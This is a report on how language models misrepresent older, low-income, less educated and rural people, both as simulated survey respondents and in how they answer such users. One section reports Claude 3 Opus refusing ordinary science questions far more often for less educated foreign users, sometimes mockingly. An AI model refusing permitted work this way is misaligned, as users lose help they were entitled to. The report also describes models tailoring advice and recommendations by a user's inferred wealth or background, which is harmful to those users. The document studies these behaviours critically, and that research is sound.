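score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people's answers / even guess's distance from people's answers)

Giving every answer the same percentage scores 0 on average, and a perfect match scores 100. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below 0. Some models can therefore partly predict how people answer. But Hu and colleagues asked for written percentages, so the result shows how well models can estimate people's answers, not which opinions they would express.

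If the complaint is that models favour the views of educated, online people, how they answer questions is a more relevant measure than how well they can estimate other groups' views. A pensioner who asks whether her bank should close its counter gets the model's answer. Its ability to estimate how other pensioners feel does her little good unless someone asks for that estimate.

### From multiple choice to free text

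The letter probabilities are only a stand-in for what a chatbot writes. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues (2024), who found that the most probable letter often differs from the answer the model goes on to write, especially in models that are worse at following instructions. Reordering the options also changed the written answers less than the letter choices, so some of the problems with letter probabilities may not affect ordinary conversation.

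Answers that are common across models seem to stay common when the format changes. *The One-Word Census* (2026) reports that when 105 models had to name a tree in one word, 94 per cent of the answers were "oak". Without the one-word limit, the share was 95 per cent. Comparisons between models were less stable. The unusualness of a model's answers in one format had a correlation of only 0.58 with their unusualness in the other. Format may matter more for questions about politics, which is a harder subject than trees.

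Measures of bias can change more. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral 7B had the highest bias score of the models tested when it chose from a list (16.4 per cent), and the lowest when it answered freely (1.4 per cent). Another model sorted the free answers into categories and sometimes wrongly marked them as expressing no view, so the real drop may have been smaller.

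The wording of a question can also prompt a model to give a socially acceptable answer. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), people and models judged short descriptions of fictional individuals. People mostly judged members of marginalised groups more harshly, while models trained to follow instructions often favoured them. The researchers suspect that words such as "trans" trigger socially acceptable answers and that the models have no general preference for these groups. Describing someone as poor or elderly in a question could have a similar effect and hide how a model treats such people when they aren't labelled.

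Models can still lean to one side in free text. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines how models rewrite people's posts. On some topics, the rewrites consistently moved towards one side, and those that reversed the writer's position were more likely to do so in that same direction. The study compares the rewrites with the original posts, not with the opinions of social groups, so it doesn't show which groups' opinions the models lean towards.

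### Skews that remain after checks for spread

Occhipinti and colleagues found a social skew and then checked whether uneven spread had caused it. They had 23 openly available models rate 7,210 tweets, Reddit comments and emails for intimacy, offensiveness or politeness, and compared the results with ratings from 971 people. When the models weren't told whom to represent, nearly all of them gave ratings closer to those of white raters than to those of Black raters. Averaged over the three tasks, every model was closer to people with a college degree than to those with a graduate degree or those with a high school education or less.

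Differences in the number of raters could have produced such gaps. If five white people and one Black person rate a comment, the white ratings can spread over several answers while the Black rating falls on only one. A model that spreads its probability over many answers will then look closer to the white raters. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with one randomly chosen rating per group for each text. Separately, they gave a model credit only when its most likely answer was also the group's most common one.

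Under both checks, most of the gaps in base models shrank sharply, and a few reversed. These results support the even-spread objection with a different kind of data. In models trained to follow instructions, the gap between white and Black raters remained in every model. The education gap also mostly remained, reversing in only two of these 12 models when each group had one rating per text.

The education gap, however, depended heavily on the task. All 12 models were closest to college graduates on politeness, but 9 of the 12 were closest to people with a high school education or less on offensiveness, and the models split evenly on intimacy. The models therefore do lean towards educated people on some judgements, but averaging over the three tasks makes this lean look more general than it is. The age group that the models matched best also varied by task.

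Earlier work on offensive language had similar results. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with about 219,000 human ratings from five collections. It measured whether the models and people gave high ratings to the same texts, so giving every text the same rating would not have improved a model's score. Only the gap in agreement between white and Black raters was consistent across the collections.

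Race and gender explained little of the agreement between models and individual raters. A statistical measure of explanatory power was 0.015 for these two factors alone, and rose to 0.213 when the researchers added how hard a text was to judge, how strict the rater was and how closely the rater agreed with others in the same group. Models matched raters better when the raters agreed with their group, as one would expect of chatbots that concentrate on a single answer.

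Some studies find gaps for the people most likely to be missing from training data. In *AlignSurvey* (2025), general-purpose models were markedly worse at predicting the survey answers of people aged 76 and over, rural residents and people on low incomes. These gaps could reflect a social skew, but a group whose members disagree with each other is also harder to predict, so that explanation needs to be checked too.

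The checks by Occhipinti and colleagues and by Alipour and colleagues don't cover income or rural residence. Alipour's team also left out age and education. Occhipinti's team excluded raters aged 70 or over and those without a high school education because there were too few of them.

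## How well do recent models reproduce the views of older, poorer, less educated and rural people?

Companies and researchers also use language models to answer surveys in place of people. They describe a person in the prompt, such as a 74-year-old widow in a village, and the model fills in the questionnaire as that person. Simulated respondents cost less than real ones. One survey company charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, and falling response rates push the cost up.

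Aaru, a start-up that sells simulated opinion, was recently valued at $1 billion, and the polling companies Qualtrics and Ipsos are developing synthetic panels, according to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*. The same article describes a pollster that added 114 AI agents to 373 real respondents, so software generated 23 per cent of the answers. In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses, without mentioning that the "people" were Aaru's models. By contrast, *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) reports that Pew Research Center does not simulate public opinion, and FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* explains that the site leaves simulated polls out of its averages.

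If a bank surveys a thousand simulated customers about closing its last counter, nobody asks the pensioner who uses it. If the model gets her view wrong, there is no real answer to correct it. Simulation is also most tempting for people who are hard to reach. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, note that earlier studies and the media had suggested hard-to-reach groups as the best use for simulated respondents. In their own tests, the models were much worse at predicting the opinions of uncommon groups.

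### How close the overall results come

Digital twins are the most detailed simulated respondents. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines them as models given rich information about a real person in order to mimic them. It cites an early study that built twins of more than 1,000 people from interviews and reported a relative accuracy of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey, an American questionnaire. Relative accuracy is the share of a person's answers that the twin matches, divided by the share that the person repeats two weeks later. A twin that matched 68 per cent of someone's answers would score 85 per cent if that person repeated 80 per cent of them.

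Later tests have been less encouraging. Pew compared surveys of digital twins with high-quality polls of real people and found that the synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, describes another study in which digital twins did not replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

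Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in whether AI can replace them. In its *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, a question that pollsters ask constantly, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because simulated respondents share the model's mistakes. In a survey of real people, ten times as many respondents would cut the random error by about two-thirds.

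The 2026 midterm elections offered a test that no model could have seen in its training data. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, simulated polls of 14 Senate races missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls. (Both figures are root mean square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.)

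*AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a British comparison between a synthetic audience made by the company Electric Twin and 7,755 people from seven online sampling services, including Prolific and samples recruited through Facebook and Instagram. The researchers, led from the London School of Economics and New York University, found that the results matched closely. This suggests that the product could replace an online panel. It is weak evidence about people whom online panels miss, who are also the people most likely to be absent from the training data.

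Newer models are not reliably better at this. In an earlier Verasight test of OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini did best, and Verasight reports that the newer o3 and GPT-5 did worse. Shor and colleagues compared 18 models' answers to 30 policy questions from 2021 with those of more than 17,000 Americans. Larger models generally did better, but the improvement over time was too small to suggest that further development would solve the problem.

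### Older people

In a 2022 European survey, adults aged 18 to 34 in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden reported more loneliness than those aged 65 and over. This makes loneliness a useful test for models, because a common stereotype is that older people are lonelier. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) checked whether three models would reproduce the difference found in the survey.

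The human figures come from 1,720 people in the two age groups. The survey company recruited its panels by random phone calls or from addresses, and interviewed people without internet access by phone. Respondents said how often they lacked companionship, felt left out and felt isolated. Each answer scores 1 to 3, so totals range from 3 to 9. The researchers told each model to answer as one adult of a given age group and country in late 2022, and gave no other details. They repeated this 50 times for each of three wordings of the prompt.

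The table gives the average score for people aged 65 and over. The figure in brackets is the older group's average minus the younger group's, so a negative number means younger people are lonelier.

| Country | Real people | Mistral Small 4 | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra, estimating the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4.06 (−1.00) | 6.02 (+0.93) | 5.19 (−0.23) | 3.40 (−0.93) | 3.99 (−0.95) |
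| Italy | 4.19 (−0.89) | 6.03 (+1.23) | 5.98 (+0.65) | 3.41 (−0.86) | 4.10 (−0.85) |
| Poland | 4.27 (−1.10) | 6.27 (+1.37) | 6.00 (+0.39) | 3.74 (−0.63) | 4.18 (−0.59) |
| Sweden | 3.95 (−1.30) | 4.80 (+0.03) | 4.57 (−0.47) | 3.37 (−0.74) | 3.85 (−0.69) |

Mistral and Terra overestimated older people's loneliness in every country, by about 0.6 to 2.0 points on a six-point range. Their averages for younger people were within about half a point of the true averages. DeepSeek underestimated loneliness in both age groups. The Mistral and Terra results fit the stereotype of the lonely pensioner, although Li and colleagues say their design can't establish that a stereotype caused them.

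Mentioning age in the prompt did not reliably reduce errors. Mistral's typical error in France was 0.50 points when the researchers left age out and used one average for both groups, and 1.00 when they included age. Mistral also got worse in the other three countries, while DeepSeek improved in all four.

The last column gives Terra's results when the researchers asked it to estimate how scores are distributed among older people, instead of answering as one of them. Its averages were within 0.1 points of the survey. This resembles Liu and colleagues' finding that models are better at reporting a country's opinions than at simulating them. A company could therefore get a bad answer by asking a model to play a pensioner, and a good one by asking the same model about pensioners in general. But the models may have learned from the survey's published results, so their estimates may be less accurate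 for questions nobody has asked before.

The results also depend on wording. Terra's age gap for Sweden ranged from −1.70 to +0.90 across three introductions that meant nearly the same thing. The study tested three models on one topic, so it can show that a stated age may produce a large error, but not how often it does.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6-sol reversed the difference between older and younger Koreans on one policy question. The model answered eight policy questions as each of 640 fictional Koreans, who had written life stories and were balanced by sex, age, education and region. The study compared these answers with two national surveys of about 3,000 people each. One question asked whether to protect the environment mainly through tougher penalties and enforcement or through voluntary efforts. Among real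 people aged 60 and over, 53 per cent preferred penalties, slightly more than the 49 per cent of those aged 19 to 29. Among the simulated people aged 60 and over, only 32 per cent did, the lowest share of any simulated age group.

*AlignSurvey*, which found a gap for people aged 76 and over, is the third study with a result on age. All three studies found sizeable errors for older people, but the direction of the errors was not consistent. They also cover age groups, which the 2023 steering test by Santurkar and colleagues left out.

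### People on low incomes

The largest recent test comparing income groups concerns life satisfaction. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, used World Values Survey records of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. Six models received each person's demographic, economic and attitudinal details and predicted that person's life satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 10. The survey also asks people to rank their household's income within their country on a ten-step scale.

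Among real people, satisfaction rose by 0.217 points with each step up the ladder. The models' predictions rose by between 0.239 points (Gemma 4 31B) and 0.284 points (Qwen 3.7 Plus), so they modestly overstated the difference between poor and rich, by 10 to 31 per cent. The margin of error for the human figure runs from 0.176 to 0.263, and only Qwen's estimate falls outside it.

The models did much worse at reproducing how much people at the same income differ from one another. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, was 2.168 points for real people when averaged over the ten income groups. It was 0.864 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.898 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 1.642 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Across the six models, it was 24 to 60 per cent too small.

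Life satisfaction varies most among real people on the lowest income step, where the standard deviation is about 3.1 points, or about 45 per cent above the average for all income groups. Claude's predictions also varied most for this group, at 58 per cent above Claude's own average, but that average was so low that the standard deviation was only about 1.4 points. On the seventh step, it fell from about 1.8 points among real people to 0.7 in Claude's predictions, which is a smaller drop in points but a slightly larger one in proportion. Powdthavee found that the models often misjudged how common very low and very high satisfaction were. A charity that used these predictions to count very unhappy poor people could get the number badly wrong.

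Powdthavee then used Claude and 2,000 of the respondents to test where the pattern comes from. Deleting household income from the profiles left the extra variety in predictions for poorer people almost unchanged, so Claude must have been drawing on other details in the profiles. Raising the stated income alone made Claude predict greater happiness, but did not steadily widen or narrow the spread of its predictions.

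The evidence suggests that models predict the opinions of low earners less accurately. *AlignSurvey* found this, and Shor and colleagues cite work by Qu and Wang (2024) in which models predicted the opinions of educated, upper-class, liberal white American men more accurately than those of other groups. Both results are consistent with Powdthavee's, because a model can correctly predict that poorer people are less satisfied on average and still be wrong about what they think of a tax.

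### People with less schooling

Qu and Wang's result also concerns education, but it describes people who are educated, wealthy, liberal, white and male all at once, so it can't show how much of their advantage comes from education.

One of the two surveys in the Korean study reported results by education. Averaged over the questions, every demographic group's simulated answers differed from the real ones by between 21 and 40 points, so the model simulated neither graduates nor people with less schooling accurately. Jang and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict which of two groups favoured a position more. Across 110 comparisons by sex, age, education, region and marital status, it was right in 49, wrong in 51 and predicted a tie in 10.

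The model predicted the direction of differences between groups about as well as a coin toss would. Some of the real differences are tiny and may be due to sampling error, so a model could reasonably miss them. But in the 39 comparisons where the real groups differed by more than 5 points, the model got the direction wrong 19 times and right 14 times. The other five models did no better overall, getting the direction right in 29 to 51 of 110 comparisons.

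Models again did better on life satisfaction. Powdthavee reports that they also reproduced which education groups had more varied answers, though not necessarily how much more varied. Much has been written about the link between schooling and well-being, but little about how Koreans with different levels of schooling feel about environmental policy measures. A model that relies on published patterns should do well on the first and poorly on the second. Any loss of accuracy for less educated people therefore probably depends on the subject, as it did when Occhipinti and colleagues compared models with raters of different education levels.

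### Rural people

*AlignSurvey* gives direct evidence of a gap for rural residents. The loneliness study compares age groups within whole countries, and the Korean study balances its fictional citizens by region. Neither separates rural from urban people, and the regional categories used by Santurkar and colleagues didn't either.

Shor and colleagues found that their models relied heavily on a person's stated party and used other traits much less accurately, which could lead to errors about rural Americans. Given a profile of a Democrat in farming country, such a model will probably give the standard Democratic answer and hardly adjust it for where she lives. Her views on guns or fuel taxes might then look like those of a Democrat in Chicago. The model would misrepresent a rural Republican less, because the standard Republican answer already reflects the views of many rural voters.

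That is an inference from how the models treated party, and it would not apply to countries where party and place are less closely linked. But it suggests that a single error rate for rural people could be misleading, because it would average people who fit the stereotype with people who don't.

### Republicans and Black adults

According to the subtitle of Pew's report, simulated surveys are especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Other tests have also found larger errors for Black Americans. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) describes a 2025 Verasight study that compared 1,500 real answers with 1,500 simulated ones and found an average error of about 8 points for the main demographic groups. For Black respondents' disapproval of Trump, the error was as large as 15 points.

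The same study found an error of 30 points for one of the smallest groups, but much of that could be sampling error. A group that makes up 1 per cent of 1,500 people has about 15 members, and a percentage based on 15 real people's answers has a margin of error of about 25 points. If 12 per cent of the sample were Black, the margin for them would be about 7 points, so sampling alone would be unlikely to produce a 15-point error.

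The results for Republicans are less consistent. FiftyPlusOne describes a February 2026 paper in which every model overestimated how favourably Americans viewed Kamala Harris, which fits a tendency to miss Republican opinion. But Verasight's digital twins were less accurate for Democrats (off by 13.8 points) than for Republicans (11.7) or independents (10.4). Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, cites Ashokkumar and colleagues, whose model was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. All of these comparisons that report race show a disadvantage for Black people, but the disadvantage for Republicans seems to depend on the questions and the system.

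The 15-point error for Black Americans and the 21-point error for Koreans aged 60 and over can't be ranked against each other, because they come from different questions, models and countries.

### Flattening and exaggerated differences

Flattening is when a model makes members of a group answer more alike than real members do. Jang and colleagues measured it by comparing pairs of people of the same sex, age group, education level and region. On the original questionnaire, two simulated people from the same category chose the same pair of options 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people.

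Models can also exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. In a Pew experiment, simulated respondents tended to do this and to present some answers as nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

These two faults often have the same cause. The table shows what happens when a model gives every member of a group that group's most common answer, for two invented questions on which older and younger people really differ by 15 points.

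| Question | Older people in favour | Younger people in favour | Real difference | Simulated answers | Simulated difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the bank counter | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 100% and 0% | 100 points |
| Keep the bus subsidy | 70% | 55% | 15 points | 100% and 100% | 0 points |

In the model's answers, everyone within a group agrees on both questions, so flattening is complete. The two groups fall on opposite sides of 50 per cent on the bank counter, so the model turns a mild difference into total opposition. They fall on the same side on the bus subsidy, so the difference disappears. Real models are less extreme, but the Korean results include a case close to the second. All of the simulated citizens chose the same position on a question about balancing work and family, compared with 61 per cent of real Koreans.

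Powdthavee's data show the first case on a continuous scale. From the bottom to the top of the income ladder, real satisfaction rises by 1.95 points (9 × 0.217), or 0.9 times the typical spread within an income group. In Claude's predictions, it rises by 2.36 points (9 × 0.262), or 2.6 times the predicted spread within a group. Relative to that spread, income matters almost three times as much in the predictions as in reality, mainly because the predictions vary so little among people on the same income. Powdthavee borrows the term "typological reasoning" for reducing varied people to a few social types.

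Part of the flattening comes from asking for one prediction per person. The details in a profile explain only some of the variation in satisfaction, and the rest comes from things such as luck, health or a recent quarrel. A perfect forecaster who knew only those details would predict the same satisfaction for everyone who shared them. If the details explained a quarter of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), the forecaster's predictions would have half the real standard deviation. Claude's predictions have about 41 per cent of the real standard deviation, which is what a perfect forecaster would produce if the profiles explained 17 per cent of the variance.

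Flattened predictions can therefore include good guesses about individuals and still misrepresent the population. A wider spread doesn't prove that predictions are good, either. Gemini's predictions had 76 per cent of the real spread, which an ideal forecaster could reach only if the profiles explained 57 per cent of the variance. That seems high for life satisfaction, so some of the variation in Gemini's predictions may come from noise or from putting too much weight on details.

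Models can also err in the opposite way. Verasight's digital twins pulled every party's answers towards an even split, which made people within a party look too divided and the parties too similar. The twins were off by 6.6 points for the public as a whole and by more than 10 for each party. The overall error is smaller because an error that makes one party look too favourable can offset one that makes the other look too hostile.

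Adding personal detail does not always correct these faults. In the Korean study, stating sex, age, education and region reduced the average error from 41 points to 30, but adding a life story left it at 31. On a question about climate technology, the life stories moved simulated support for one position from 76 per cent to 12 per cent, when the real figure was 51. Jang and colleagues also built agents from the records of 498 real participants in a 2017 Korean debate on nuclear reactors, and these agents did not match the participants' initial opinions. However, Powdthavee cites work in which richer information about individuals restored much of the missing variety. Some of the difference may arise because a life story invented by a model adds no evidence about the person.

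Small choices by the researcher also affect the results. When Shor and colleagues changed only the order in which a prompt listed a person's traits, some estimates of public opinion moved by more than 10 points. Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* cites a paper in which the psychologist Jamie Cummins similarly found that a few decisions about the set-up can greatly change how well simulated samples match human ones. A company that tried several set-ups and kept the one that looked most plausible would have no way of knowing whether its results were accurate or just matched its expectations.

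### A good average can hide a misread group

Sen and colleagues reviewed 211 studies and found that 29 per cent, about 61, conclude that models are representative. Of these, 30 per cent, about 18, did not test the model across groups or within them.

Even an honest study of this kind can miss a large error. Suppose older people make up a fifth of the population, and 70 per cent of them want to keep the bank counter, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else. The overall figure is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40 = 46 per cent. A model that gave 46 per cent for every group would match the total while understating older people's support by 24 points. *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, by Bisbee and colleagues (2024), found a similar weakness in ChatGPT. Its average answers were very close to those in a major American election survey, but the relationships it produced between people's traits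 and their answers would often have led a researcher to the wrong conclusion.

Looking only at the difference between groups can also mislead. DeepSeek estimated the loneliness gap between younger and older Italians to within 0.03 points, but only because it underestimated loneliness by similar amounts in both groups, 0.82 points in the younger and 0.78 in the older.

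## Do rural, low-income and older people get worse answers?

A model that misjudges what pensioners think may still answer a pensioner's questions well. If it answers her badly, there are two likely reasons. It may have learned too little because few people wrote about her village or circumstances. Or it may have learned enough but still give her a worse answer because of a detail in the conversation, such as her age or schooling.

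A model may give some users worse answers because it lacks relevant knowledge or because it reacts to a description of the user. Researchers can tell these causes apart by asking the same question with and without the description. If the model is right only without it, missing knowledge isn't the cause. Most audits compare user descriptions in this way, so they measure how models react to the descriptions and reveal little about the effects of sparse training data.

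### The same questions from different users

The audit by Poole-Dayan and colleagues appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a leading AI conference, in March 2026, but it tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which date from 2024 or earlier. Each model answered 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, with either a short biography of the user or no information about them.

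Some of the biographies combine several traits. "Jimmy" comes from a small town in Texas, had little schooling, writes in dialect, and likes fishing and old cars, and any of these could change the answers he gets. The researchers therefore also wrote pairs of biographies that differ only in schooling, with similar language and identical hobbies. The table gives the share of science questions each model answered correctly for these users.

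| Description of the user | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Schooling made little difference for Americans. On the science questions, Claude scored 2.4 points lower for the less educated American than for the educated one, but the same gap for Iranians was 25.5 points. On the questions about misconceptions, the gaps were 2.5 and 11.1 points. Llama did worse on the science questions with any biography than with none, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, so the extra text itself may have lowered its scores, whoever it described.

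The MIT Center for Constructive Communication's public summary, *Study*, reports significant drops across all three models and both sets of questions. This overstates the drops for GPT-4. Its science score barely changed in the matched comparison and fell by two to three points for less educated users in a separate one.

Claude's refusals follow the same pattern. It refused almost 11 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, but only 3.0 per cent from less educated Americans, slightly less than when it was given no user biography. Its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking 43.7 per cent of the time. It declined one technical question as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

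Claude clearly had the knowledge, because it answered the same questions correctly for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human feedback training may be responsible, either because raters who know little about a subject reward answers that confirm their mistakes, or because developers discourage answers that might mislead someone. They tested neither idea. Some of the published replies suggest a simpler cause. When asked how to beat inflation, Claude replied in broken English that people "in my village" don't worry about such things. It seems to have played the person described in the biography instead of answering them. If so, the result is partly due to how the prompt was written.

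### When nobody states a label

People rarely describe themselves to a chatbot. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used real conversations from PRISM, the dataset that links people's chats to their profiles. They placed each conversation before questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts, then compared the answers across groups. Llama 3 and Qwen3 answered differently depending on the user's age, among other traits. After conversations with older people, the models' answers to the political questions leaned more conservative.

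*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) largely repeated the test with three other models, the newest being Qwen 3.6, and measured how large the differences were. Even the groups that differed most got different answers to about two questions in 50 at most. Where salary advice differed significantly, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $342, while the suggestions in two individual conversations could be $20,000 apart. Education was among the traits that mattered least.

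These findings are compatible because the probabilities a model gives to "yes" and "no" can shift slightly without changing its answer. Kearney and colleagues measured those probabilities, while Neplenbroek and colleagues recorded the answer, which is what a user would see.

The gaps may be small because the models can't identify users' traits from their writing. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked a more powerful model, Kimi K2.6, to guess people's traits from their PRISM conversations. It scored 33.0 on education, compared with 33.3 for random guessing. On age, it did better than random guessing but no better than always guessing the most common age group.

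The topic of a conversation affected the salaries Gemma 3 suggested more than the user's social group did. When two people had discussed the same topic, their suggested salaries differed by $1,483 on average if they belonged to the same social group, and by $1,508 if they didn't. When they had discussed different topics, the differences were $1,677 and $1,681.

Topics can still act as a proxy for social position. Conversations about job hunting or budget travel lowered the salary a model suggested, and conversations about luxury travel raised it. Someone short of money could therefore get less ambitious advice without mentioning income. How often this happens is unknown, because neither of the two collections of conversations records income or separates rural from urban users. The participants had also signed up for paid online tasks, so they probably include few people who struggle with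 technology.

Explicit demographic labels tend to produce larger effects than the clues in ordinary conversation. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) signalled age, gender or ethnicity to seven models in six ways, including names, explicit statements and earlier chats. Explicit statements produced the largest differences between groups. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) also reports that results vary with the type of cue, whether names, dialect, chat history or labels. A name alone may have no measurable effect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names was significant after statistical correction.

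So a study that puts "less educated" in the prompt probably overstates how much worse the answers get in a first conversation with a stranger. It may be more accurate for chatbots that remember their users, since a stored note that someone is a retired farm worker is also a label. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite ChatGPT's memory feature as a concern.

The way people write can also affect the answer. *Lost in Translation* (2026) finds that models' replies tend to mirror the quality of a prompt's content, organisation and vocabulary, but that weak grammar and spelling do not carry over in the same way. The study concerns non-native English, but a native speaker with little schooling who asks a muddled question might also get a less organised reply, without the model inferring anything about who is asking.

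### Explanations and financial advice

*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models adapt explanations to a student's social background, whereas a good tutor adapts them to what the student already knows. The researchers gave four models, including GPT-4o, profiles of 100 Indian and 100 American students that listed traits such as income, location and type of college. In one task, the model chose which of five worked problems, from easy to hard, suited the student. In another, it explained a problem, and the researchers used readability formulas to estimate the school grade a reader would need to understand the explanation.

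Income had a significant effect on the complexity of explanations in every model and in both countries. The effect sizes, which are the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within them, ranged from 0.21 to 0.81. If complexity follows a bell curve in each group, a random high-income profile would get a more complex explanation than a random low-income one about 56 per cent of the time at 0.21 and about 72 per cent at 0.81. Urban profiles also got more complex explanations than rural ones. The gap between the most privileged and most disadvantaged combinations of traits reached 2.55 school grades.

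Writing at a lower grade level isn't necessarily worse teaching. Flesch-Kincaid, one of the three formulas the researchers averaged, lowers the grade by 0.39 for each word cut from the average sentence. Shortening sentences by six or seven words would therefore produce a gap of about 2.55 grades on that formula without changing the mathematics, and many students would prefer the shorter version.

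The problem is that the models simplified explanations according to income and caste, even for students at the Indian Institutes of Technology, which admit students through a highly competitive exam. Students there with low incomes or from disadvantaged castes got explanations about 0.9 grades simpler than their privileged peers did. The models could write the more complex version, so a lack of training data about the subject wasn't the cause. However, the prompts asked for an explanation suited to the student and gave mostly social traits as information. In a real lesson, the student's own questions and mistakes would give a model better evidence, and the effect of income might shrink.

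*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) contains 31,734 answers that GPT-4o gave to fictional Indians who all made the same request for financial advice. The model also had to estimate each person's wealth before and after following the advice, although the prompt gave no financial details. The table shows the average estimates for some of the profiles, in thousands of rupees.

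| Profile | Assumed wealth | Wealth after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 84 | 123 |
| Urban | 234 | 302 |
| Location not stated | 234 | 296 |
| Uneducated | 52 | 80 |
| College educated | 204 | 266 |
| Education not stated | 81 | 114 |
| Aged 25 | 14 | 58 |
| Aged 70 | 699 | 800 |

GPT-4o assigned people who didn't mention where they lived the same wealth as city dwellers, which fits the idea that a model's default user is urban. But people who didn't mention their schooling got figures much closer to those of an uneducated person than to those of a graduate, so the default user in this test was not simply the educated urban person who writes much of the web.

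The guesses have some basis. Rural Indians do have less money on average, and older people have had longer to save. Mahajan also found that the estimates for different states closely tracked the states' actual income per person. But an average is a poor basis for advising an individual, and an adviser would ask how much money the person has. A 70-year-old widow without savings who asked for help could get a plan that assumes she has 699,000 rupees, and a prosperous farmer could get one meant for someone with very little.

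### Shopping for the user

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and the technology company Cisco, tested 13 models as assistants that search and choose on a user's behalf. The models could read the profiles or email inboxes of 32 fictional users, all called Alex, who made identical requests for flights, health insurance or a doctoral programme. For each request, the model recommended five options from the same list of 200. In 325,000 trials, eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users.

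Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest gap. The flights it recommended to wealthy users cost $198 more on average, and the insurance cost $284 more a month. GPT-5.5's gaps were $92 for flights and $122 a month for insurance. When the researchers hid the financial part of the profile, the gap in flight prices nearly disappeared in the capable models. Hiding the user's job instead left most of the gap, and sometimes widened it. The models could also infer wealth from emails unrelated to travel, though the gap in flight prices with the full inbox was only about a third as large as with direct access to the profile.

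Low-income users did not clearly get worse recommendations than wealthy ones. Giving models personal information about the user raised the price of recommended flights by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for low-income users. For insurance, the price rose by $172 for wealthy users and fell by $14 for low-income users, though the $14 drop was too small to distinguish from zero. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash served wealthy users worse, recommending flights that averaged $336 for them and $128 for low-income users.

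An insurance plan with a lower monthly price can cost more over the year. For wealthier people, the models tended to recommend more comprehensive plans with lower deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts paying). Suppose one plan costs $150 a month with a $7,000 deductible and another costs $300 a month with a $1,500 deductible. Someone with $5,000 of medical bills would pay $6,800 in total under the first plan and $5,100 under the second, if the insurer covers everything above the deductible. If a model steered a chronically ill person on a low income with those bills to the first plan, she would pay less each month but $1,700 more over the year. The study measured the price of the plans the models recommended, so it can't show how often the recommendations would leave someone worse off.

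OpenAI says the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). Each trial also consisted of a single request, so users could not object to the first suggestions.

### When tailoring helps

Tailoring an answer to a user can help when it relies on a fact relevant to the request. If a pensioner says she can't walk far, nearby restaurants are better suggestions than distant ones. If she has mentioned only her age, favouring nearby restaurants relies on a guess about her mobility, which may be wrong. A sensible test is to state how far she can walk and see whether mentioning her age still changes the answer.

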